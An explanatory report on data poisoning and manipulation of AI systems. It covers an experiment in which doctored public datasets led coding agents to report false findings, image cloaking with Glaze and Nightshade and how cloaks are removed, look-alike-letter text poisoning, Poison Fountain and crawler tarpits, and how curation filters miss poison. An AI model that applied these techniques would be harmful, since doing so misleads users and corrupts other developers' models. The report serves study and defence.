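Some companies have more to gain from changing what scientists conclude about a product than from getting a chatbot to recommend it. *Distributed Denial of Science*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon University, begins with the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, which wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". Companies that wanted favourable research used to pay for studies and recruit scientists to put their names on them. The paper examines whether a company could now alter a public dataset and wait for honest scientists' AI agents to find it.

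The researchers took real datasets on five subjects, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars. They made two doctored versions of each, one that contradicted a finding the real data supported and one that exaggerated it. They invented rows or changed values, and always added a misleading description. They then uploaded one version at a time to a data-sharing platform. The folder was private so that nobody else could download the data, but it looked public to the agents.

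Three commercial agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, received requests to research each subject. The requests came in three styles, from a single neutral sentence to a long call for critical analysis, and none mentioned a dataset. Five repeats of each combination made 450 runs (3 agents × 5 subjects × 2 versions × 3 requests × 5 repeats).

The agents downloaded the doctored data in 84% of runs and presented false findings from it without caveat in just under half of all runs. Gemini presented such findings in 62% of its runs, Claude in 55% and Codex in 31%. The two versions of the doctored data worked about equally well, so a company could have pushed the conclusion in either direction. The agents noticed something wrong in only 27 runs, and in 23 of those they attributed it to honest error. Sometimes they criticised the real dataset instead, because the description of the doctored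 one contained complaints about it.

Asking the agents for critical analysis reduced the share of runs with a false conclusion from 61% to 27%. This was largely because they were less likely to find or use the doctored data; they were not significantly better at recognising it. A stricter instruction worked much better. It told the agents to check whether credible papers had cited a dataset, whether its numbers looked plausible and whether they matched related data. In 150 runs with this instruction, no agent presented the false findings without a caveat. But the instruction also warned of deliberate manipulation, so the agents knew what to look for.

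The researchers gave the agents search tools for the platforms that held the doctored data, which probably made the data easier to find than it would be on the open web. They describe the attack as "so far unobserved", and no company is known to have carried it out. The commercial motive is clearest for self-driving cars, where the researchers invented mileage figures that made the cars look safer or more dangerous than human drivers. The attack worked least often on this subject, at 36%.

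### Decoys for crawlers and copiers

Companies also feed useless or harmful data to other people's machines to protect themselves. In March 2025 Cloudflare, which shields many websites from attacks and unwanted traffic, introduced AI Labyrinth. When a crawler ignores a website's request not to copy it, Cloudflare can lead the crawler into a maze of AI-generated pages through links that human visitors do not see. This wastes the crawler's time and helps identify it as a bot, because a person would be very unlikely to follow several such links in a row.

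Cloudflare fills these pages with accurate scientific material unrelated to the website, saying that it does not want to spread misinformation. A model trained on them would learn some ordinary science, so they are poorly suited to poisoning. They are meant to waste the crawler's resources, whereas some of the tarpits that volunteers run are also meant to damage the model.

Developers of language models have a stronger reason to interfere with training itself. A competitor can send a model thousands of questions and train a cheaper model on the answers, a technique called distillation. In 2025 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University proposed a defence called antidistillation sampling, which slightly changes how the original model chooses its words so that the answers are still useful to a reader but a model trained on them learns less. This fits the definition of data poisoning better than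 anything a GEO firm does, because the developer alters text in order to change the behaviour of a model that somebody else will train. Honest customers may also be affected, since stronger protection makes the answers less accurate.

People rarely call either measure an attack. Security experts have used decoys against intruders for decades, and they normally regard the system's owner as the defender. The owner can also point out that the decoy harms only those who take something without permission. An artist who alters her own pictures can say the same, and under NIST's definition, a developer that uses antidistillation sampling is as much an adversary as she is. The difference in language seems to come mainly from who usually hires security experts. Who is in the right depends instead on whether the crawler or the competitor was entitled to the data.

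### Competitors, criminals and disgruntled staff

Security vendors' guides to data poisoning commonly warn about competitors, criminals and disgruntled employees. All three have plausible motives, but there are few public cases of any of them poisoning training data.

The best evidence of such manipulation concerns criminals. In 2018 a Google researcher reported that spammers had made at least four large attempts within a few months to mistrain Gmail's filter by marking huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. They used the technique from the early spam filters, but to let spam through.

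The best-known case involving an employee was at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In 2024 the company dismissed an intern and sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), accusing him of sabotaging his colleagues' model training by tampering with code, which would not be data poisoning. ByteDance said rumours of losses in the tens of millions of dollars were exaggerated.

There is no well-documented public case of a company poisoning a rival's training data. Some cases may have gone unreported, because a well-targeted attack is hard to notice and a company that discovers sabotage has little reason to publicise it. In the 2022 survey of 139 practitioners, some said they had encountered poisoning. But companies have easier ways to beat a rival. To poison a rival's data, a company would need access to it and would then have to wait for the next training run, while a GEO firm can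 place a few articles and check the result within days.

Vendors also have an interest in how their customers see the threat, as the makers of spam filters did in 2006. Microsoft sells both an AI assistant and security software, and its article on memory manipulation includes search queries for customers of that software. But every request Microsoft found came from a real business promoting itself, not from the hackers or scammers usually suspected. A customer who worries mainly about intruders will restrict access to its training data, which won't protect it from a supplier's "Summarize with AI" button or a planted comment on Reddit.

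## Can artists and writers protect their work by altering it?

Artists can alter their pictures so that some models learn the wrong thing from them, but a determined copier can often undo the alteration with ordinary software. The technique, called image cloaking, makes small changes that are hard for people to see but mislead a model trained on the image. The two best-known tools, Glaze and Nightshade, come from a group at the University of Chicago. Artists use Glaze to stop people from copying their style, and Nightshade to damage the models of developers who take pictures without permission.

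### Hiding a style

Someone can copy an illustrator's style by downloading an existing open model, such as Stable Diffusion, and fine-tuning it on her pictures. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) reported in *Glaze* that this took as few as 20 pictures and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. A Reddit user did this with the work of the American illustrator Hollie Mengert and gave the model away.

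A part of an image generator called the feature extractor converts a picture's pixels into a list of numbers called features, which the model uses to represent the picture. Two pictures can have similar features even when they look different to a person. Earlier face-cloaking tools, such as Fawkes, exploit this, but Shan and colleagues found them too weak to protect art. Face recognition software mainly needs features that identify a person, whereas a generator has to rebuild the whole picture, so its features also record objects, positions and colours. Shifting all of these would take a very visible change, so Glaze concentrates on style.

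The software first picks a target style, T, that is fairly far from the artist's own. It then uses an image generator to redraw her picture, x, in that style while keeping the subject and layout. The redrawn picture, Ω(x, T), is only a guide, and she never posts it. Finally, the software searches for a small change, δ, to the original picture that solves this problem:

minimise Dist(Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T))) over δ, subject to |δ| < p

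Φ is the feature extractor, so the two expressions inside the brackets are the features of the cloaked picture and of the redrawn one. Dist is the distance between them. |δ| measures how visible the change is to a person, and p is the limit on it. The two pictures show the same subject in the same layout, so their features differ mostly in style, and the search uses most of the small permitted change to alter the style features.

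In practice, the software minimises a single sum:

‖Φ(Ω(x, T)) − Φ(x + δ)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0)

The first term is the squared distance between the features. LPIPS is a standard estimate of how different two images look to people, and α sets how heavily the software penalises a change above the limit p. If p is 0.05, a change scoring 0.04 adds nothing, while one scoring 0.07 adds 0.02α. The artist then posts x + δ. A model fine-tuned on enough of her cloaked pictures learns to connect her name with a blend of her style and the target.

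Shan and colleagues asked artists to judge the results. The artists rated the protection successful more than 93% of the time, compared with under 5% for pictures without Glaze. The figure was still 87% when the copier had three uncloaked pictures for every cloaked one, and stayed above 85% when the copier tried countermeasures such as adding noise or compressing the pictures. However, an artist could rate the protection a success because the copy was ugly, even if the style was still recognisable. Shan and colleagues also recruited the artists through professional networks, including an association that was raising money to fight AI companies, so many probably wanted the tool to work.

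Most of the artists surveyed would accept some loss of image quality in exchange for protection. At the usual limit of 0.05 on changes to the image, 92% said they would post the cloaked version of a picture on their own website. Almost a third said they would still do so at 0.2, where anyone could see the changes.

### Confusing a whole model

Glaze works best when most of the pictures in a small training set are cloaked. But a large image generator learns from hundreds of millions of pictures, and any one artist made very few of them. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, addressed this problem by attacking one word at a time, so that a poisoner only has to outweigh the clean images for that word. In LAION-Aesthetic, a dataset of 600 million captioned images, they found that only about 0.1% of the images were associated with "dog" and 0.04% with "fantasy".

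The crude way to poison a model is to publish pictures of cats with captions about dogs. This took 500 to 1,000 such images to work, and a filter that checks whether captions match pictures caught 89% of them. False descriptions would also harm blind people, because screen readers read them aloud. Shan and colleagues wrote that such descriptions "should not impact normal users", since browsers display them only when an image fails to load.

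Nightshade avoids both problems by using a real picture of a dog with an accurate caption and giving it the features of a cat. The software first has an image generator produce a typical cat, called the anchor image, xᵃ. For a dog picture xₜ with the caption t, it then solves this problem:

minimise D(F(xₜ + δ), F(xᵃ)) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ < p

F is the feature extractor, D is the distance between two sets of features, δ is the change to the picture, and p again limits how visible the change can be. The problem has the same form as Glaze's, but the target is a different object instead of the same picture in a different style. Generated anchors help because they are typical pictures of cats and all shift the model in the same direction, while real photographs vary too much to do this. A model trained on enough of the altered pictures learns to connect the word "dog" with the features of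 a cat.

In 2023, fewer than 100 poisoned images were enough to make Stable Diffusion XL, then a leading open model, draw the wrong thing for a chosen word. The damage spread to related words, so poisoning "dog" also affected "puppy" and "husky". But the researchers updated an already trained model with 100,000 new images rather than training one from scratch. If "dog" was as common in those images as in the LAION-Aesthetic dataset, only about 100 of them concerned dogs, so there were about as many poisoned images for the word as clean ones.

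The researchers also trained a smaller model from scratch on a million images. The number of poisoned images needed rose in proportion to the number of clean images on the subject, averaging about 2% of that number. This supports the idea that a well-known subject takes more poison, which the experiments with language models left largely untested. The larger models had originally learned each concept from an average of 986,000 clean images. If the same 2% applied to them, poisoning one concept during the original training would take about 20,000 images. An organised group might manage that, but a single illustrator probably could not.

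In the paper's most alarming result, the researchers poisoned 250 concepts with 100 images each, and Stable Diffusion XL began to produce poor images even for unrelated requests. Its quality scores approached those of random noise. The researchers had added these 25,000 poisoned images to 100,000 clean ones, so a fifth of the data in the update was poisoned.

These results are dated and may not apply to current image generators. Nightshade depends on the developer's model having a feature extractor similar to the one the artist's software used. In the 2023 tests, it succeeded 72% to 90% of the time when the two models differed, but all four models were of the same general type.

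Shan and colleagues presented Nightshade as a deterrent. Developers can ignore a website's request not to copy its pictures, and the owner usually cannot tell whether they did. If some of the pictures might be poisoned, ignoring the request becomes risky and paying for a licence more attractive. Detection alone would not defeat this purpose, because a developer that spots Nightshade pictures and leaves them out of training has done what the artist wanted. The artist loses only if the developer can remove the alteration and train on the picture anyway.

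### Taking the cloak off

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They cloaked 18 pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the cloaked pictures, and generated images for ten prompts per artist. Five paid raters compared each image with one from a model fine-tuned on the uncloaked originals, and said which looked better and which matched the artist's style more closely. If the cloak gave no protection, raters would choose the image from the model fine-tuned on cloaked pictures 50% of the time, compared with about 0% if the cloak worked perfectly.

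The most effective way to remove a cloak was to add random noise to the picture and then run it through an upscaler, an AI tool that enlarges pictures. The upscaler was trained on noisy images, so it removed the noise along with most of the cloak. For the typical artist, raters then chose the image made from the cloaked pictures at least 40% of the time, whichever tool cloaked them. Hönig and colleagues used existing methods, so a copier could have done the same on the day Glaze came out.

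Glaze often failed even when nobody tried to remove it. Using a popular fine-tuning program instead of the one in Glaze's own tests raised the score to 30%. Hönig and colleagues calculated that the original tests implied a score of at most 10%.

The raters were not artists. Most of the artists the researchers approached did not want to help expose the tools' weaknesses. Hönig and colleagues argue that ordinary people's opinions matter too, because they are potential customers. A more important limit is that the score is relative. A score of 50% means the cloak made no difference, but the copy may still be bad, and for some artists the model produced poor imitations even from clean pictures. The tools also protected some artists much better than others, and artists cannot check which group they are in.

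*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) exploits the fact that anyone can download the cloaking tools. A copier can run Nightshade on thousands of pictures and train a model to recognise the difference between the clean and cloaked versions. Given a new picture, LightShed detects whether it is cloaked, estimates the cloak, and subtracts it. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), which ran LightShed on pictures cloaked with Glaze, Nightshade or both, writes the subtraction as x_clean = x − δ̂, where x is the cloaked picture and δ̂ is the estimated cloak.

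The University of Cambridge, where Foerster is a doctoral student, reports that LightShed detected Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy and effectively removed the cloaks. The filters that Nightshade's makers tested missed about half the poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones, so a developer using them would discard many usable pictures. If LightShed wrongly flagged only 0.02% of clean pictures, a developer with a billion of them would lose 200,000, too few to matter much.

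Other researchers looked at why cloaks fail. Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, studied a light form of fine-tuning that leaves the model unchanged and teaches it one new "word" for whatever appears in a few pictures. During training, the program mixes each picture with random noise and asks the model to predict the noise:

zₜ = √āₜ · z₀ + √(1 − āₜ) · ε

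Here z₀ is a compressed version of the picture, ε is the noise, and āₜ falls from 1 to 0 as the step t rises, so the picture gradually disappears. When there is almost no noise, the model does best by predicting none, whatever the picture shows. When the input is almost all noise, the model can return it unchanged. It therefore learns most from the picture at low to middle noise levels. Cloaking software uses the same kind of calculation, so it concentrates its effect at those levels and leaves the higher ones comparatively clean.

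The researchers trained the model only at the higher noise levels and only on the part of each picture that contained the object. They first compressed the pictures to weaken the finest details of the cloak. Against six kinds of cloak, this method worked better than earlier countermeasures and gave results about as good as training on clean pictures. It is less clear how well it would work for copying a style, since a style fills the whole picture and the copier cannot separate it from the background.

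By 2026, people copying protected pictures no longer needed these specialised methods. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) prompted general image-editing models to remove noise from protected pictures. They tested six protection schemes, including watermarks and a tool against deepfakes, and removed or weakened the protection in most of their tests. Newer and larger models generally worked better.

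Their evidence on art is limited. They tested Mist but neither Glaze nor Nightshade, and their study with human raters used pictures of cats, with 15 participants in one part and six in the other. The raters strongly preferred images based on pictures that OpenAI's GPT-4o had cleaned to images based on LightShed's output or on the upscaling method. In more than 80% of comparisons, they even thought the GPT-4o images fitted the request better than images based on the untouched originals. Cleaning alone should not improve on the original, so GPT-4o probably redrew the cats to look more typical. A copier who wants a particular artist's style could lose some of it that way. The raters also saw no significant difference between images from clean pictures and images from pictures with Mist still on them, so it is unclear how much protection there was to remove.

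Pleimling and colleagues then tried to design a better cloak by optimising it against one of their own cleaning models. For the deepfake tool, only about three of the 17 new cloaks (17%) survived. They suggest hiding the protection in broad, gradual variations across an image, which cleaning disturbs less than fine detail. A watermark of that kind looked more promising, but cropping 0.7% off the image destroyed the watermark.

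These papers differ on who the attacker is. In the paper on Glaze, the attacker is the person copying the artist's style. In the paper on Nightshade, by many of the same researchers, it is the person who publishes poisoned pictures. Styborski and colleagues call the cloak an attack and its removal a defence, while Hönig and colleagues call the person who removes it a forger.

### The artist has to go first

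All cloaks share a weakness that better software will not remove, which is that an artist has to choose her cloak when she posts the picture, and the copier can respond later. Once someone has downloaded the picture, or a web archive has saved it, she can't replace the cloak on that copy with a stronger one. The copier can try several removal methods and keep the best result, or wait a year for a better method. As Hönig and colleagues point out, the tool has to work for every artist against every method, while a copier needs only one method that works on one artist. Any uncloaked pictures she posted years ago also help the copier.

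Glaze's makers accepted much of this from the start. Shan and colleagues wrote that they were "under no illusion" that the tool would stay effective in the long run, and that they had repeatedly told users so. They wanted to give artists some protection while courts and legislators caught up.

They have also disputed particular attacks. In late 2023, they answered an early removal method called IMPRESS with *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*. According to Hönig and colleagues, their main objections were that IMPRESS relied on automatic scores instead of human judgement and worked poorly for living artists whose work the model did not already know. Both objections were fair, but the upscaling method overcame them. Human raters judged it, and it scored 43.5% for contemporary artists and 42.2% for historical ones.

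Hönig and colleagues told Glaze's makers about their results before publication, and the makers released Glaze 2.1 in response. *GLEAN* (2024) reports that the makers said the new version resisted such attacks better, and that removing a cloak this way also lowered the picture's quality. Later that year, *GLEAN* trained a removal tool on pictures with the 2.1 cloak and reported promising results. The update did not improve the protection of pictures that artists had already posted with an older version.

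A temporary cloak can still be useful. In the Glaze survey, more than 81% of artists said that their style had changed over their career, and half of those were less worried about people stealing their old styles. Such an artist might be satisfied with two or three years of protection. Cloaks may also stop copiers who don't notice them, though this advantage shrinks as people become able to remove cloaks by typing one sentence into an image editor.

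Someone copying one artist can run 20 pictures through an image model at very little cost, but running a billion through it would be expensive, so a large developer would probably want a cheap detector first. The developer also needs to act before training. Shan and colleagues found that a poisoned model still gave the wrong images 84% of the time after training on 200,000 more clean pictures, and they argue that the developer can then do little except go back to an earlier version. The artist's disadvantage therefore depends on the developer checking its data in time.

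The greatest risk to artists is probably overconfidence. Someone who believes a cloak works may post pictures she would otherwise have kept offline, and Hönig and colleagues warn that this could leave her worse off than having no tool.

### Music, voice and writing

Researchers have proposed similar protection for music, recorded speech and video. The tools change a recording slightly so that a model learns the wrong thing from it while people notice little or nothing. Hönig and colleagues expect these tools to have the same weakness, since a musician cannot recall a song that people have already downloaded. Their prediction is reasonable, but they tested only images, as did Pleimling and colleagues.

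Text is harder than images to alter without anyone noticing, because characters can't be adjusted by tiny amounts as pixel colors can. One option is to replace letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic letter that resembles a Latin one. Computers process these as different characters, so a language model may split the altered word into unfamiliar pieces. *Hijacking Text Heritage* cites an experiment in which changing 10% of the characters altered this splitting 70% of the time.

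The paper's own experiment, from April 2026, tested whether look-alike letters could stop software from identifying who wrote a text. They did once about 37.5% of the words contained one, but this threshold is rough because the test sentence had only eight words, and 37.5% is three of them. The paper suggests that someone could publish a whole book altered in this way to poison any AI trained on it, but it did not test this by training a model.

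Using look-alike letters would probably not work for long. The paper cites other research showing that software can easily detect them and change them back, and a developer would need only a table of which characters resemble which. Some developers already use language models to rewrite web pages, which might also remove the look-alikes.

The alteration would also inconvenience the author's readers. A sighted reader might notice nothing until she searched the page for an altered word and could not find it. A blind reader could have much more trouble, because a screen reader works from the character codes and may mispronounce an altered word, skip a letter or read out the letter's name. Altering three words in every eight could make a story very tiring to listen to. The paper does not discuss this problem. The author could offer an unaltered version for screen readers, but a crawler could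 copy it.

Some fan fiction writers have used a simpler method, publishing sexually explicit stories to spoil AI training data. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (Taylor, Mire and colleagues, 2026) describes these writers and others who took their work off the public web.

### What artists want

Taylor and colleagues interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States, who worked in media ranging from crochet to video games. The paper appeared in April 2026, but the interviews took place between March and May 2024, before most of the research on removing cloaks. Only one of the artists made a living mainly from art. The artists generally disliked generative AI, rating it 2.13 out of 5 on average, though the researchers had also invited people with positive views.

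Most of their complaints were about consent. They used words such as "stealing" for what developers had done, and one compared it to tracing, which fan artists condemn when it is done without permission or credit. The same artist had no objection to people using templates another artist had shared for that purpose. In the much larger Glaze survey, conducted more than a year earlier, many participants were also more upset that developers had taken their work without permission or payment than that AI art existed. One said that she or he "would have no problem" with it given both.

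Consent would not satisfy everyone. One interviewed artist worried that even a model built with permission could produce images that insulted other people. Another did not trust developers to respect an opt-out, and several were more concerned about employers using AI to cut jobs. Some wanted clear labels on AI-generated work, partly so that artists could trace copies of their own work. Many refused to use generative AI at all, out of solidarity with other artists. Cloaking can help an artist refuse the use of her work, but it cannot get her paid or credited unless it leads a developer to negotiate.

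The interviews contain very little about whether artists expect cloaks to work. Only one participant discussed poisoning tools. He assumed they were already disrupting the datasets, but he liked them because the models might start to produce stranger and more interesting pictures. Another participant doubted that a written request not to copy a story "would actually stop anybody", but she was talking about notices at the top of fan fiction. Neither comment shows what artists in general believe, and neither does the enthusiasm for Glaze and Nightshade. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, but some of them may have wanted mainly to protest.

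Taylor and colleagues suggest that websites could automatically cloak every picture on upload. This would spare artists the work and protect people who have never heard of the tools. But it would also give copiers a huge supply of pictures with the same kind of cloak, and a good reason to learn how to remove it.

One artist in the study had stopped posting pictures online and now shows work only in person. This is much more reliable than a cloak, but few professionals can realistically do it. In the Glaze survey, more than 95% of artists posted their work online, and about half of those had removed some of it or expected to. Of the artists cutting back, 55% thought doing so would significantly affect their careers.

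## Has anti-AI poisoning reached training data?

Opponents of AI have got a little generated text into training data, but nobody has shown that it changed a model. The only confirmed case is a single page of nonsense in a public dataset, produced by a crawler tarpit, a tool built mainly to waste crawlers' time. By June 2026, a web archive that many developers draw on also held 14 documents from Poison Fountain, a campaign whose stated aim is to damage AI models.

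### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain is a web service that generates faulty text and computer code. Participating website owners set up their sites to feed this material to AI crawlers. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the project's statement of purpose, which calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and says the project wants to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". A member told The Register, a technology news site, that nobody could stop a technology that had already spread worldwide, and that "what's left is weapons".

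Artists who use Nightshade mostly want developers to ask permission or pay, but Poison Fountain offers developers neither option. The user atomic128 drew attention to the project in *Poison Fountain*, a January 2026 thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News. One reader took the project for a way of making developers pay for data, but another replied that its website didn't read like that at all.

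Sources disagree about when the project started. Landymore wrote on 12 January 2026, the day after The Register's report, that the project had launched the week before. Zhang and colleagues list its release as December 2025 in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, the first large study of such tools in use, but do not explain the date. The developer opened a Reddit forum for it in February 2026. The service may have run for a few weeks before anyone publicised it, but early January 2026 is the best-supported date for the public launch.

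It is also unclear who is behind it. The Register's source said the members work for major US AI companies, but there seems to be no other public evidence for this. Zhang and colleagues describe a service that one developer operates.

### Tarpits

The two best-known volunteer tarpits, Nepenthes and Iocaine, date from January 2025. Nepenthes generates its pages with a Markov chain, which picks each word based on what followed the preceding words in some source text. Short stretches read normally, but the text as a whole is meaningless. Every page links to more generated pages, and the server sends them slowly to keep the crawler waiting. Iocaine serves crawlers titles, strings of words and links, with no article text.

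Zhang and colleagues tested how well this wastes a crawler's time. They ran a crawler on their own copy of Iocaine and on an ordinary site with pages of the same size and the same number of links. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In the maze, each request turned up more than four new addresses, and when the researchers stopped the crawler after 1,500 requests, it still had 5,053 addresses waiting. A crawl like this ends only when it hits a limit set by the crawler's operator, so a low limit would make the tarpit much less of a nuisance.

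A tarpit can trap crawlers even if AI developers discard every page they collect from it, so any effect on a model is a bonus for the tarpit's operator. Poison Fountain, by contrast, can work only if its output gets into training data.

### A false death from rabies

In June 2026, Search Assist, an AI feature of the search engine DuckDuckGo, showed users a claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Members of a Reddit group had been spreading a joke that Vice President JD Vance had died of the disease, and in one version Vance had infected Trump before dying.

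The group is r/poisonai. *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), from the Australian trade publication AdNews, calls it r/poison, but a Reddit spokesperson in the same article calls it r/poisonai, as does Dellinger's *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (2026). The group started in January 2026 and had 45,000 subscribers by the time of the incident, according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. It is separate from Poison Fountain's forum, r/PoisonFountain.

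Several reports called the incident data poisoning. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, attributes the incident to "poisoned training or input data", but poisoning training data is quite different from poisoning input data.

DuckDuckGo's false answer about Trump's death was almost certainly the result of retrieval manipulation. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the answer cited a false article on the site WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report, so the system had apparently found the story by searching. The timing also fits, since the story dated Trump's death to 7 June and the press was reporting DuckDuckGo's answer by 25 June. DuckDuckGo soon corrected the answer, although it could not have retrained the models behind its AI features, which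 come from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

WKNA49 probably mattered more than Reddit because it presented the joke as news. Tom's Guide took WKNA49 for an official news channel, but its status is unconfirmed. There was also a data void around the story, since reliable outlets had little reason to publish a denial.

The posts could still enter a training corpus later, but that corpus would also contain a huge number of documents about what Trump did after 7 June.

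Reddit took no action against the group because it judged the posts to be clearly satire. People reading r/poisonai can see that, but a search system that retrieves the claim from another site may lack the context to identify it as satire. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that the group was doing much the same thing as brands that try to appear in AI answers. He is right about the technique, since the GEO firms that promoted an imaginary bracelet in China also planted false pages for chatbots to find.

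### How common is poisoning?

Zhang and colleagues tried to measure what opponents of AI do. They collected 931,640 posts made in 25 Reddit communities between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026. Fifteen of the communities oppose AI, four support it, two host debates about it, and four discuss AI in general. The researchers searched the posts for 46 known tools and actions, which produced 23,913 matches, and had a language model read each match. It identified 3,312 "anti-AI actions", a term that covers posts asking how to use a tool or discussing it in detail, as well as posts by people who have used one.

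Only 151 of the 3,312 actions (4.6%) involved data poisoning. This figure depends heavily on what the researchers counted:

- About half of the actions came from the general communities, where people mostly discussed software for detecting AI-written text. In the communities devoted to the conflict over AI, poisoning made up about 7% of actions.
- The researchers counted most posts about Nightshade as image cloaking, although Nightshade also poisons models. Counting every post that names it as poisoning would raise the overall share to at most 19%.
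- The keyword search missed most actions that involve no named tool, such as opting out of training. In a random sample of 2,000 posts that the search had passed over, the researchers found 31 more actions, which suggests about 14,000 in the whole collection. Poisoning would probably be a smaller share of that larger total.
- The 25 communities do not include r/poisonai, and a keyword search would miss most of its jokes anyway.

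Even with these uncertainties, poisoning looks like a minority activity. By July 2025, more than a million Cloudflare customers had chosen simply to block AI crawlers. In the Reddit data, the researchers found 465 threads about nine leading tools, including Glaze, Nightshade and Poison Fountain, but only 57 of those threads included someone claiming to have deployed one.

Poison Fountain also depends heavily on one person. Of the 151 poisoning actions, 59 came from its forum. The developer wrote 53.6% of the forum posts whose author is known and 22.9% of the forum's 3,182 comments, and announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026. But the service doesn't need many active members, because connected websites serve each new version automatically. Their owners may never post on Reddit, so the forum is a poor guide to how many sites are distributing the poison.

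Toxic posts, meaning those rude or disrespectful enough to drive others away, made up 30.0% of posts in the communities devoted to the conflict, compared with 4.4% in the general ones. Within the same community, however, people who posted about anti-AI actions were less likely than others to post toxic messages. The researchers found 14 posts in pro-AI communities that criticised image cloaking. Six questioned whether it worked, and none opposed its use in principle.

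### Filters that check form

Reddit users disagreed about whether the output of these tools would survive a developer's filters. In the threads with testable claims about this, 11 said it would and 16 expected the filters to remove it. To test this, Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026 and generated several thousand pages with Nepenthes and Iocaine.

Three people checked 322 of the Poison Fountain documents by hand. They found at least one defect in 219 of them (68.0%): an invented programming command, a misuse of a real one, a false fact, or broken logic. One program was valid code, but it saved an empty value in exactly the cases where it should have saved a real one. They found nothing wrong with the other 32% of documents, so a model might learn something useful from those. Ordinary code has bugs too, and the researchers don't report a comparable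 check of it, so it is hard to say how much worse than normal 68% is.

They then ran the material through four public curation pipelines. The one for code, from the open programming model StarCoder2, removes duplicates, automatically generated files, files with very long lines and similar clutter. It kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from the software-sharing site GitHub. The share of defective documents barely changed, from 66.5% before filtering to 65.2% after.

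This result assumes that the faulty code reaches the sources StarCoder2's developers collect from. They used files from public repositories, not web pages, so somebody would have to upload the code to a public repository. At least one volunteer tool already automates such uploads.

The results for text varied much more. The researchers used the pipelines behind three public datasets, FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline:

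| Material | Kept by FineWeb | Kept by C4 | Kept by DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Nepenthes | 5.6% to 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |

FineWeb removed Poison Fountain's text more often than it removed ordinary English web pages, while C4 removed it slightly less often. Among ordinary pages that passed the language check, FineWeb kept 33.2% and C4 kept 46.8%. The poison appears to survive both pipelines more often when compared with the ordinary web in all languages, but that comparison is misleading because only 28.1% of the unfiltered pages were in English and the pipelines discard other languages.

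However, nearly all the removals came from a single rule that most words must contain a letter, and none were made because the text was wrong. Most of the text imitates technical documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols, and real documentation fails the rule even more often. FineWeb kept 27 of the hand-checked text documents, and 23 of those were defective.

The researchers also copied the page layout of a blogger's homemade tarpit and filled it with nonsense generated by a Markov chain. FineWeb's pipeline kept 91.9% of these pages. When the researchers removed the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs, it kept only 16.4%, although the text was just as nonsensical as before.

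Some commenters on Hacker News had predicted that standard statistics would easily expose Poison Fountain. One suggested measures of how far a text departs from normal English. Zhang and colleagues used perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, and the poison looked more normal than the real web, with a median of 31 compared with 42 for FineWeb. Trained quality classifiers did no better. DCLM-baseline's classifier rated 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text as good enough to keep, but only 11.2% of real English web pages.

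The same commenter suggested asking a small language model whether a document made sense. Zhang and colleagues tried something similar with six language models, giving them the same instructions as the human checkers. The best model's agreement with the human labels was 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.92 among the human checkers. That model still matched the human labels on 80% of documents, which might be good enough for a developer who doesn't mind losing some good data.

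The filters were equally poor at catching poison known to work. The researchers tested examples from three published attacks, including backdoors in a language model and a code-completion tool. The poisoned versions passed about as often as the clean ones, differing by at most 6.4 percentage points.

All four pipelines are public. Other Hacker News commenters pointed out that large AI companies spend heavily on data quality and test which data improves their models. These companies' private filters may well catch more than the public pipelines do, but outsiders can't check.

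### In the archive and in a dataset

Filters matter only for documents that a crawler has collected. AI companies do not publish what their crawlers collect, so Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl, the public web archive. In Reddit posts, they found eight web addresses that supposedly served generated material to crawlers. An address can appear in the archive without the poison, so they checked each page that Common Crawl had stored from these addresses between January and June 2026.

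Three of the eight sources had got generated material into the archive, a total of 564 distinct documents: 495 from Nepenthes, 55 from the blogger's tarpit and only 14 from Poison Fountain. The total therefore mostly measures how much tarpit nonsense a crawler has picked up.

The figure of 564 leaves out 4,353 documents that Common Crawl had also stored from two websites run by Iocaine's developer. The researchers excluded them because no Reddit post in their data had disclosed those sites. Including them would make the total almost nine times as large, but Iocaine's pages rarely pass filtering.

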